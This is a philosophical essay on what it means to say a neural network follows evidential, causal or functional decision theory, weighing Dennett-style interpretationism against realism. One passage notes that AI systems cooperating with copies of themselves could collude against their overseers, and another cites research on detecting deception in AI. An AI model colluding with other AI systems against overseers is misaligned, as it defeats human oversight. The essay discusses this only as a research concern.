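# Realism and interpretationism about the decision theories of neural networks

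## What does it mean to say that a neural network follows a decision theory?

A decision theory is a rule for ranking an agent's options, given how likely the agent thinks each possible outcome is and how much it values each one. Philosophers developed the two best-known rules, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), to describe how a rational person should choose. Researchers have since begun to apply these labels to neural networks, saying for example that a language model "is evidential" or "is causal". It is not obvious what would make such a claim true. Two people can agree about every choice a network makes and still disagree about whether the label fits, partly because the label has more than one meaning.

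### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, taking into account everything that matters to the agent, including moral principles. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates both with a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Suppose a forager has credence 0.8 that it is a paddy straw, and gives utility +1 to a good meal, −1 to staying hungry and −100 to death. The expected utility of eating is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by credence: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2. Going hungry has an expected utility of −1. A forager who maximises expected utility therefore doesn't eat the mushroom, even though it is probably a paddy straw.

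The forager's choice does not affect what kind of mushroom it is, but often the probabilities do depend on the act. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives another example, a student who reasons that studying is a waste if she is going to pass and also a waste if she is going to fail, so she should have fun. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, with utility 1 for passing without fun, −8 for failing without fun, 5 for passing with fun and −2 for failing with fun. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has −0.6. The calculation uses the probability of each outcome *if* the agent takes the option, and decision theories differ over how to understand that "if".

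### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. For an option a, with a sum over the possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here P(o | a) is the agent's credence in outcome o given that she chooses a. Her choice counts as evidence about the world, like any other fact she might learn.

CDT weighs outcomes by what choosing the option would cause:

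EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To evaluate it, one takes the agent's causal model, sets the action to a as if by outside intervention, cuts the action's links to its usual causes, and updates only the probabilities of things causally downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate how this differs from conditioning on the action. A woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1 bill, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if one imagines her taking the $1 with the situation otherwise unchanged, she ends up poorer than if she had taken the $100. Some other formulations of CDT use subjunctive conditionals ("if she were to...") in place of Pearl's operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal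 Decision Theory*, all the formulations give equivalent recommendations when a case meets their background assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT). It evaluates each possible output of the agent's own decision procedure, assuming that every run or accurate prediction of that procedure gives the same output. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. In the formal account given by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, CDT intervenes on the act, while FDT intervenes on the decision rule behind it. FDT is the least finished of the three theories, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out which facts depend logically on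 a procedure's output.

### Newcomb's problem and two relatives

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which EDT and CDT conflict, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases puts the million in the opaque box if and only if he predicts one-boxing. Nothing she does afterward can change the contents. For simplicity, let utility equal dollars.

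An agent who follows EDT takes her choice as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

She takes one box. An agent who follows CDT notes that her choice has no causal path to the contents, so her credence that the box is full, call it q, is the same number under both options:

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

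Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. This is the same argument the student made, except that here the thing treated as independent of the choice really is causally independent of it.

With these payoffs, the EDT calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so the example does not need a figure as high as 99%. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes predictors of modest accuracy that someone could build today from statistical patterns, and argues that a participant facing one should take both boxes. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the participant could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation, and even CDT would recommend one box.

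One-boxers point out that people who take one box almost always leave as millionaires. Two-boxers answer that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. According to Neal, fifty-seven years of debate have not produced a consensus. The dispute matters less for describing an agent than for advising one, because an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem is a clue to which rule it follows, regardless of which rule is correct.

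In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version that replaces the lesion with a gene. Smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility, cancer subtracts 10, and her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining has −2, so she abstains. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 whatever her credence that she has the gene, so she smokes.

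Most people find abstinence odd here, because it means giving up a pleasure to avoid bad news. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence" that if the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has all the available evidence about whether she has the gene, and smoking gives her no more. She can then follow EDT and smoke. EDT therefore usually, but not always, recommends abstinence, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge versions of EDT on which agents both smoke and take two boxes.

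The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Two agents who reason alike choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An EDT agent treats her choice as a sure sign of her twin's, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. A CDT agent defects because defecting adds $1,000 whatever the twin does. EDT can still favor cooperation when the two agents are only likely to choose alike. Suppose two suspects serve one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves eight. An EDT suspect who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does expects 2.4 years from silence and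 4 from confession, so she stays silent.

An FDT agent takes one box, because an accurate predictor has in effect run her decision procedure already, and cooperates with her twin for the same reason. She smokes, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning. The usual verdicts are these:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | abstain | smoke | smoke |
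| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

One-boxing alone therefore fits EDT and FDT equally well. A variant with two transparent boxes distinguishes them, because an agent who sees that both boxes are full takes both under EDT and CDT but leaves the $1,000 under FDT.

Humans seldom meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that AI systems might, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code or weights. They also worry about some safety proposals that set several AI systems to police one another and rely on each to defect against the rest, because systems that cooperate with their near-copies could collude against the people who oversee them.

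### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It takes in numbers that encode the input, and each layer combines them according to its weights and transforms the results, until the last layer outputs numbers. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better on some measure. After training, the weights and the layout of the layers together determine the function. Programmers write the layout and the training procedure, but they do not write code that multiplies credences by utilities and picks the option with the largest sum. If the network does anything like that, it does so because of training.

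A language model is a network of this kind that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning goes back into the network as input, so it can shape the answer. But it is still output, and a chain of thought that works through an expected-utility calculation does not by itself show that the answer came from that calculation.

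In the formal model of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026), each agent has one variable, D, for the decision theory it follows and another, M, for its subjective model of the world. An EDT agent is one whose D has the value "EDT", which causes it to pick the act with the highest conditional expected utility according to M. The value of D therefore settles whether an agent follows EDT. A neural network's weights are not labelled in this way. Without a labelled M, it is also harder to infer a network's decision theory from its choices. If a network takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, for example, its choice might fit CDT, or it might fit EDT combined with a credence of one half that the predictor is right.

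For readers who doubt that a network can have credences, Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests looser counterparts of belief, desire and credence that do not presuppose a mind. In this looser sense, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. Chalmers would place a network's standing attitudes in its weights and its momentarily active ones in its activations, the numbers that a particular input produces inside it.

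### Three meanings of "the network is evidential"

The remark may mean only that the network's choices match EDT, in the sense that it picks the options EDT ranks highest over some range of problems. This claim about inputs and outputs requires a stated range, which could be three puzzles or everything the network might ever meet. It also requires assumptions about credences and utilities, since EDT can't rank options without them. A lookup table can match EDT in this sense. A table that lists "one box", "abstain" and "cooperate" next to descriptions of the three problems above matches EDT's usual verdicts on them, even though it contains no probabilities.

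A more demanding claim is that the network's internal procedure computes EDT. This requires that some internal states represent the options, the probability of outcomes given each option and the value of those outcomes, and that the network combines them at least roughly as the formula does on the way to its choice. A network's choices can match EDT's without any of this, as the lookup table shows. Conversely, a network that computes EDT may not make the matching choices, because with poor estimates of the conditional probabilities it could do the calculation correctly and still take both boxes.

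People who say that a language model follows EDT sometimes mean instead that it endorses EDT when asked. For example, it writes that one-boxing is rational, or that an agent should treat her own acts as evidence. Philosophers have written a great deal in defence of each theory, and a model trained on their texts might reproduce the arguments for EDT without choosing as EDT recommends. Similarly, a professor may defend two-boxing in print for thirty years and still take only the opaque box when she faces the choice herself.

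The ambiguity is older than neural networks. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read the EDT formula as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about what information to use and how to imagine each option, or as an algorithm that a person could follow or a programmer could build into a machine. In a thought experiment the choice of reading rarely matters, because the author stipulates what the agent is like. For an actual network the question is empirical, and different claims need different evidence. The network's choices are direct evidence about whether it matches EDT, and its answers to questions are direct evidence about whether it endorses EDT. Whether it computes EDT is a question for what Chalmers calls mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a system by its internal mechanisms, whereas behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs.

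### Interpretationism and realism

Suppose a network's choices match EDT over a wide range of problems, and nobody knows how it arrives at them. Is it evidential?

Interpretationists hold that an ascription, meaning a statement that a system has a certain belief, desire or decision theory, is true if it belongs to the best interpretation of the system's behaviour. On this view, the network follows evidential decision theory (EDT) if that theory, together with suitable credences and utilities, describes and predicts its choices well. In support, interpretationists can point out that people ascribe beliefs to one another without looking inside anyone's head.

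Realists hold that a network follows a decision theory only if internal states or processes of the right kind produce its behaviour. A network that looked up its choices in a stored list would not follow evidential decision theory on this view, however well the theory predicted those choices.

Economists and philosophers have a similar dispute about humans, under other names. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) uses "behaviourism" for the view that the preferences and beliefs in social-scientific theories merely redescribe what people do, and "mentalism" for the view that they are real phenomena, on a par with electrons. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* (Elliott 2026) contrasts "constructivists", who treat preferences as fundamental and probabilities as a way to represent patterns in those preferences, with realists, who think credences help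 cause preferences. According to *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015), philosophers typically interpret decision theory mentalistically, and economists behaviouristically.

These pairs of terms overlap with interpretationism and realism but do not match them exactly. The economists' debate is mostly about whether credences and utilities are real, and less about the rule that combines them. Interpretationists also disagree about what information an interpreter may use. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how one could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch, a task that Davidson named radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter can use only the stranger's behaviour, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about the stranger, including what is inside his head.

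## Is it enough that the description predicts what the network does?

Interpretationists say yes, with some conditions on what counts as a good description. The best-known version of their view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) compares two attitudes to the question of whether someone has a certain belief. Realists think it is like the question of whether she has a virus, since there is a fact inside her that outsiders can only guess at. Interpretationists think it is more like the question of whether she has style or talent, where the answer partly depends on what the asker cares about. Dennett thought each side was partly right. Whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is an objective fact, but it is a fact about how well a certain method predicts her behaviour, and only someone who uses that method can see it.

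### Three stances

Someone who takes what Dennett called the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she works out what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if something such as extreme cold stops the clock from working as designed.

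Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs. By default, she assumes it has true beliefs about anything that matters to its interests and that it could have learned from experience. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. She also starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and weakens that assumption where she has to. The stance often doesn't yield one exact prediction, but it is still a great help in narrowing the possibilities. In a typical chess position, it may leave half a dozen sensible moves out of a much larger number of legal ones.

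Dennett holds that all it takes for a system to have a belief is that the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour includes that belief. Applying this view to decision theories takes an extra step, because his method of prediction doesn't distinguish between them. Suppose an interpreter knows that a network wants money and that it believes the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate. If she assumes only that the network will act to get what it wants, she can't predict whether it will take one box or two. She has to add a rule, such as EDT, to the interpretation.

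### Useful fictions and real patterns

An instrumentalist could accept all this as practical advice and still deny that the ascriptions are true. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking a second-best path. Thinking this way was useful for protecting a water pump, but hardly anyone believes that lightning wants things. An instrumentalist thinks of "the network is evidential" in the same way.

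Dennett disagreed. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict every movement on Wall Street from the positions of the particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers on the phone. But he argued that they have missed something real if they don't see that the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. A human who knows nothing about the particles can predict a great deal just from knowing what the broker wants.

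In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made the idea of a pattern more exact. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, all produced by the same program, which drew alternating blocks of ten black and ten white dots and then added random noise. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. A frame with little noise has a much shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88..." More noise means more exceptions to list, and for the noisiest frame this description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone can come up with the description.

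His other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with three switches on, and any other cell switches off. Nothing in this world is hidden, and anyone can calculate its future exactly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who recognised it could predict its next configuration by working out a good chess move, instead of tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Similarly, a neural network's developers can read every weight but have no practical way to predict its choices from them.

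A pattern in this sense is more than a convenient fiction, because whether the shorter description exists doesn't depend on the observer. People can get rich by betting on such patterns, whereas astrologers, according to Dennett, have got rich only by selling the patterns they think they see in events.

However, a real pattern need not reveal the process behind it. Dennett also made striped frames by scattering dots around five centres and sharpening the blurry result. With some tuning, one could make the two kinds of frame hard to tell apart. He used this against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought the patterns people describe when they talk about beliefs are real only if matching structures in the brain produce them. Dennett replied that evolution can shape behaviour to fit a good rule that is not represented anywhere, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics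 without representing them. Training might likewise shape a network to choose as EDT recommends without giving it anything that resembles the formula. Dennett called his position a milder sort of realism, but since it requires no particular internal states, it is a form of interpretationism.

### Charity and the problem of Karl

Dennett's instructions for assigning beliefs and desires are fairly loose. Davidson and Lewis, in their work on radical interpretation, were more explicit about what constrains the interpreter. In a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, Davidson took as his evidence the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. The interpreter then has to work out what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, because each depends on the other. The principle of charity makes this possible. It requires the interpreter to interpret the speaker as consistent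 and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) thought we should attribute to the stranger, whom he called Karl, the beliefs we would have reached from his evidence, including the mistakes we would have made. Giving Karl our own beliefs would be a cruder form of charity. Likewise, Karl's desires should be roughly what our own basic values would lead to if we had his beliefs, with some allowance for upbringing. For example, he may have learned to like raw eel.

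Lewis added a "Rationalization Principle". Of all the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility according to the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. He thought that basic decision theory just organises what everyone already assumes about people.

But he took the decision rule for granted. For the details he referred readers to Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory is evidential. Someone who asks whether a network follows EDT or CDT wants to find out its rule as well as its credences and utilities, and some philosophers argue that radical interpretation fails when the rule is also unknown.

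### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a network 100 variants of Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, each with two options, and records its choices. The variants differ in their payoffs and in how accurate the predictor or twin is.

Next she assigns the network credences and utilities. Following the principle of charity, she assumes it believes what its evidence supports, so if a prompt states that the predictor has been right 80% of the time, she gives the network a credence of 0.8 that the predictor will be right again. She also assumes that the network prefers more money to less, unless she has a reason to think otherwise. She then calculates what each theory recommends and compares that with what the network chose. EDT matches 95 of the choices. CDT recommends two-boxing or defecting every time and matches 15.

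Anyone who already has the questions can reconstruct the answers from a list of 100 bits, one per choice. Suppose it takes 40 bits to state "it is evidential", including the credences and utilities. The researcher must also list the 5 exceptions. She needs 7 bits to say how many there are and about 26 to identify them among the roughly 75 million possible sets of five. The total is about 73 bits, fewer than the 100 in the list, so the pattern is real by Dennett's criterion.

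If there had been 15 exceptions, identifying them would have taken about 58 bits. The total would then have been about 105 bits, more than it takes to list the answers. With these numbers, the description saves bits only if there are 13 exceptions or fewer.

The result also depends on how much data she has. If the network departed from EDT at the same rate of 15% over 1,000 choices, the description and its 150 exceptions would take about 655 bits, compared with 1,000 for the list. The 40 bits stay the same however many choices there are, so they matter less as the number of choices grows. A description that doesn't save bits over 100 choices might therefore still capture something real about the network.

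Beating the list is not enough either. The network in the example took one box or cooperated 85 times out of 100, so "it always picks the cooperative option" has 15 exceptions. If that sentence takes 10 bits to state, the sentence and its exceptions take about 75 bits in total, almost as few as EDT's 73. To tell the two descriptions apart, the researcher needs more questions on which they disagree, such as ones where the predictor is no better than chance.

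Biologists do something similar with animals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence of a learned habit.

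The figure of 40 bits is the weakest part of the calculation, because the length of a description depends on the language it's written in. A language with a one-letter word for "evidential" would make the description shorter. Dennett considered an extreme version, in which one gives each frame a name and sends the name. It doesn't work, because a system with a name for every possible frame needs names as long as the dot-by-dot list. Still, two sensible languages could easily differ by a few bits, so I wouldn't read much into a difference between 105 and 100.

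The bit count also explains why charity matters. The researcher could remove all five exceptions by giving the network a strange belief for each, for example that the predictor in question 17 was drunk. But this shortens the description only if stating those beliefs takes fewer than 33 bits. Dennett made a similar point about someone who insists that a woman did not believe a gun was loaded, because she took the bullets for chocolates in foil. One can always save an interpretation this way, but it soon gets so long that nobody should accept it.

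### Would a thermostat or a lookup table qualify?

The intentional stance seems to work on almost anything. Dennett's example was the lectern in front of him. One could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and this description correctly predicts that it won't move.

Dennett replied that we learn nothing from the description, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. Thermostats are harder to dismiss, and he was willing to grant them a few very thin beliefs. A thermostat's state is hardly about temperature, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank if someone connected it to one. If we add eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, the device becomes much harder to connect to a different system, and its states come to be about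 heat and this particular room. Dennett saw only differences of degree between the thermostat and us.

The description-length test can handle a small lookup table. Listing a table's answers to three decision problems takes three bits, so a 40-bit description of the table as evidential is longer than the list itself. A huge table is a more serious problem for the test. Following a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block, Smith and colleagues consider a model that stores a response to every question. If its answers matched EDT over millions of problems, the short description would be excellent by the test's standard.

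Some interpretationists would accept the result. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, hold that very simple creatures may have beliefs and desires, because having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. Others could answer that the table could not be built. Smith and colleagues note that storing every output of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for every input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that matches EDT over such a range must be doing something cleverer than looking up stored outputs.

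That answer is true but doesn't settle the disagreement. A realist can agree that nobody will ever build the table and still insist that it wouldn't follow EDT if somebody did. In an intermediate case, a network might memorise the standard answers to famous puzzles and work out the rest. Its choices on the famous puzzles would then be weak evidence of any rule it follows elsewhere.

### Does the answer depend on the interpreter?

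The Martians can predict us without mentioning beliefs, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of creatures as limited as ourselves. Dennett answered that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would work is an objective matter, and the pattern is there even if the Martians have no use for it.

Dennett also conceded that two conflicting interpretations can both describe real patterns. Suppose that Jones and Brown each have a compact interpretation of the same woman, Ella, and that both make money by betting on what she will do. They agree about most things but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise, and they may disagree even about whether she will take her own life. Whichever of them is wrong can put it down to the errors he allowed for, just as he could if he were wrong about what she would order for dinner. If both keep winning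 in the long run, Dennett thought, no deeper fact makes one interpretation correct. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought this comparison too reassuring, because Jones and Brown make different predictions.

This is a large concession for someone who wants to know whether a network follows evidential decision theory. One interpreter may care about thousands of ordinary choices and another about a few with very high stakes, so they may reasonably prefer different descriptions.

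Robert Williams, a recent defender of interpretationism, thinks a theory of what beliefs are cannot give the interpreter's interests this role. If what Ella believes depends on Brown's beliefs and projects, then what Brown believes must depend on somebody else's, and so on in a circle. Williams holds instead that a subject has whatever beliefs and desires the correct interpretation attributes to her. Lewis had taken a similar view, using his all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question of how the physical facts determine the mental ones. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, which quotes Williams's objection, adds that the interests that matter are the subject's own. If we ever interpreted a lion, we should do so in terms of what lions care about. Using our own interests instead would be as silly as denying that bees see ultraviolet just because we can't.

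I think this answer protects the objectivity of ascriptions better than Dennett's does, but it assumes there is only one correct interpretation. Dennett's example of Ella suggests that there may sometimes be several.

### Will the description hold for new choices?

In the worked example, the researcher fitted her description to choices that the network had already made, and it might fail on the next hundred choices. Interpretationists can reply that they never meant to count only past choices. Dennett asked for behaviour that the stance predicts "reliably and voluminously", which includes behaviour nobody has seen yet. On this view, if the description fails on new problems, it was not the best interpretation of the network's behaviour as a whole, and the network was evidential only over a narrower range.

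This protects the definition, but it makes the ascription much harder to verify. The researcher can hold back some of her questions and test the description on those, which guards against fitting it to accidental patterns in the others. But this test doesn't show how the network will respond to questions unlike any in her set, and there are formal limits on what past choices can establish about them. She needs a reason to think that whatever produced the pattern will continue to produce it.

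Dennett gave such a reason for humans: evolution designed us to believe and want roughly what we should. He allowed for exceptions, since fatigue, injury and self-deception all produce behaviour that the intentional stance handles badly. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for readers interested in AI safety, extends the point to distribution shift, where a system meets situations that differ from those in which it was observed. In an unfamiliar enough situation, treating the system as a rational agent may work no better than the design stance does for a clock full of liquid helium. An interpretationist can examine a network's training and internals to judge how likely that is. On her view, these are evidence about what the network will do, but its behaviour is still what makes the ascription true or false.

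### What happens with language models

People who use language models take the intentional stance all the time. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who decides that the model mistakenly thinks she is using a different software tool, and who fixes the problem by telling it which one she has. For their own work, they adopt Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by modelling it as an agent with that belief.

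Lederman and Mahowald reach interpretationism from a puzzle about language. Language models sometimes make up a new name for a new thing. The name can't inherit its meaning from earlier use, which is a problem for the view that models only pass on what people have written, like a photocopier. If models have beliefs, desires and intentions, it is easy to explain how the name gets its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can say models have them, because interpretationism requires only that this hypothesis explain the models' behaviour well.

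It is less clear what models want. *Making the "stance" explicit* describes it as very useful to think of base models, which are trained only to predict text, as having beliefs, but of little use to think of them as having goals. Saying that a base model wants to predict the next word accurately adds nothing to saying that its developers trained it to do so. If that is right, there is a problem with calling a base model evidential, because without goals it has no utilities to put into EDT's formula.

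Smith and colleagues note that it is usually safe to assume that animals want to eat, mate, and avoid getting hurt, so one can infer their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. When a chatbot says that it would take only the opaque box, it may be valuing the million dollars. It may also be trying to give an answer the user would approve of, in which case the dollar amounts in the researcher's calculation are the wrong utilities.

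Smith and colleagues found that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. Suppose a model takes one box, but takes both when the prompt begins by calling it a professor of decision theory. The prompt may have changed its credences about the predictor, or the model may be acting as it expects such a professor to act. An interpretationist could say that the network follows a different theory in each context, but then she needs a separate description for each. If there are many contexts and few choices in each, these descriptions together may be no shorter than the list of choices.

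We often settle such questions about people by comparing what they say with what they do. A model that only produces text gives us less to compare, since it also chooses a box by writing a sentence. Smith and colleagues expect agents that write code or operate software to provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. That evidence would help us interpret the agents, but we would still have to work out why they acted as they did.

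Some people who take Dennett's approach to AI rely less on prediction. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks many people will find a predictive standard too dependent on the observer, and asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine models' internal representations as well as their dispositions to act.

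## Which internal facts would make the description true?

Realists think an ascription needs to do more than predict a network's choices to be true, but they disagree about what else is needed. The least demanding version requires only that the network have states that play the roles of beliefs and preferences in our best theory of how it chooses. Dietrich and List defend a view of this kind about people.

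A more demanding version requires separate states for credences and utilities, both of which help to cause the choice. A network would fail this test if it learned a single score for each option from past rewards, without separately recording how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes similar conditions that Jerry Fodor proposed for beliefs and desires in general. The states must have content, so that a belief can be true or false, they must have causal powers, and what people ordinarily assume about beliefs and desires must be mostly true of them.

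The strictest version adds that the network must combine these states as the decision theory does, using P(o | a) if the theory is evidential and P(o | do(a)) if it is causal. Only this version is directly about decision theories, because a network could have clear credences and utilities but combine them by a rule that no philosopher has proposed.

### Dietrich and List's argument

Dietrich and List were replying to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who had argued for a "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer held that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories with the same implications for choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List think this confuses the evidence for a theory with its claims about what exists. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists detect electrons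 by the trails they leave in a cloud chamber, but hardly anyone concludes from this that only the trails exist.

An economist could therefore use only choices as evidence and still believe that preferences exist apart from choices. The economists' term "revealed preference" suggests this, since a choice can reveal a preference only if the two are different.

To work out what a theory says exists, Dietrich and List consider every way the world could be that would make the theory true on its intended reading. Whatever is present in all of them is something the theory can't do without. Particle physics needed the Higgs boson in this sense long before anyone detected one. Their argument has three premises:

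1. Our best theories of economic decision-making can't be true unless something plays the roles of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories need in this way as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

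The first premise is hard to dispute for economics, where nearly every theory of individual choice contains a preference ordering, a utility function or a probability function. Some critics of economics would deny the third premise, but few economists would. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which anyone who thinks a theory only has to get the observable facts right will reject. Dietrich and List reply that scientists don't normally believe the observable parts of a theory and treat the rest as fiction. Anyone who accepts our best theory of particles and then asks whether quarks really exist is either asking an unnecessary question or doubting the theory.

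A critic might also accept that something real corresponds to the preference function but deny that it is a mental state. Dietrich and List answer that if something plays the role of a preference, that is at least a good sign that it is one. They allow that the theory may idealise these states and capture only their structure, so their view is close to Elliott's structural realism.

The first premise is the weak point for neural networks, because nobody has a well-established theory of how language models choose, and the best one might not mention credences or utilities. Dietrich and List themselves see no reason why a theory of choice must describe the chooser as maximising anything. Both people and networks may rely on rules of thumb instead. The argument therefore supports only the claim that if EDT is part of the best theory of a network's choices, and no rival rule does equally well,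 we should treat the network's credences and utilities, and presumably EDT itself, as real.

This sounds a lot like interpretationism, which also starts from whatever description best accounts for behaviour. They differ when more than one description fits the same choices. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest offered a small, a medium and a large apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. She may have complicated preferences about apples and their surroundings, follow a rule of politeness, or want her hosts to like her. Her choices fit all three explanations, but Dietrich and List think there can still be a fact about which is true, because the explanations imply different mental processes. Asking her or watching her in other situations might help to identify it. They also quote the economist Peter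 Wakker, who expects models that match the underlying processes to be more useful in unforeseen cases.

### Okasha and Thoma

Okasha argues that the right reading of decision theory depends on its purpose. The mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but we can't do without the behaviouristic one when we use the theory as a norm. "This network is evidential" is a description, so on Okasha's view the mentalistic reading is better here. The behaviouristic reading would apply if someone were checking whether the network's choices are consistent. One standard condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Choices can meet that condition whether or not any calculation produced them.

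Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading even for people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. Suppose Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when both are available each day. Her flatmate can easily explain this by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to keep calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist can't model the choices with just the outcomes "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", because her preferences would then be inconsistent. The outcomes have to be more detailed, such as "drinks tea, has an important meeting, and doesn't use up the last tea bag".

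On the mentalistic reading, she must have an attitude to each of these detailed outcomes, but Thoma thinks we often have no reason to believe she does. She may weigh her liking for coffee against her wish to keep calm and make a choice without forming an attitude to the detailed outcome. Thoma would rather treat the preferences in the model as a summary of choices and use them to infer the simpler attitudes behind them. The theory then also applies to habitual choices, and to rats and pigeons, whatever goes on inside them.

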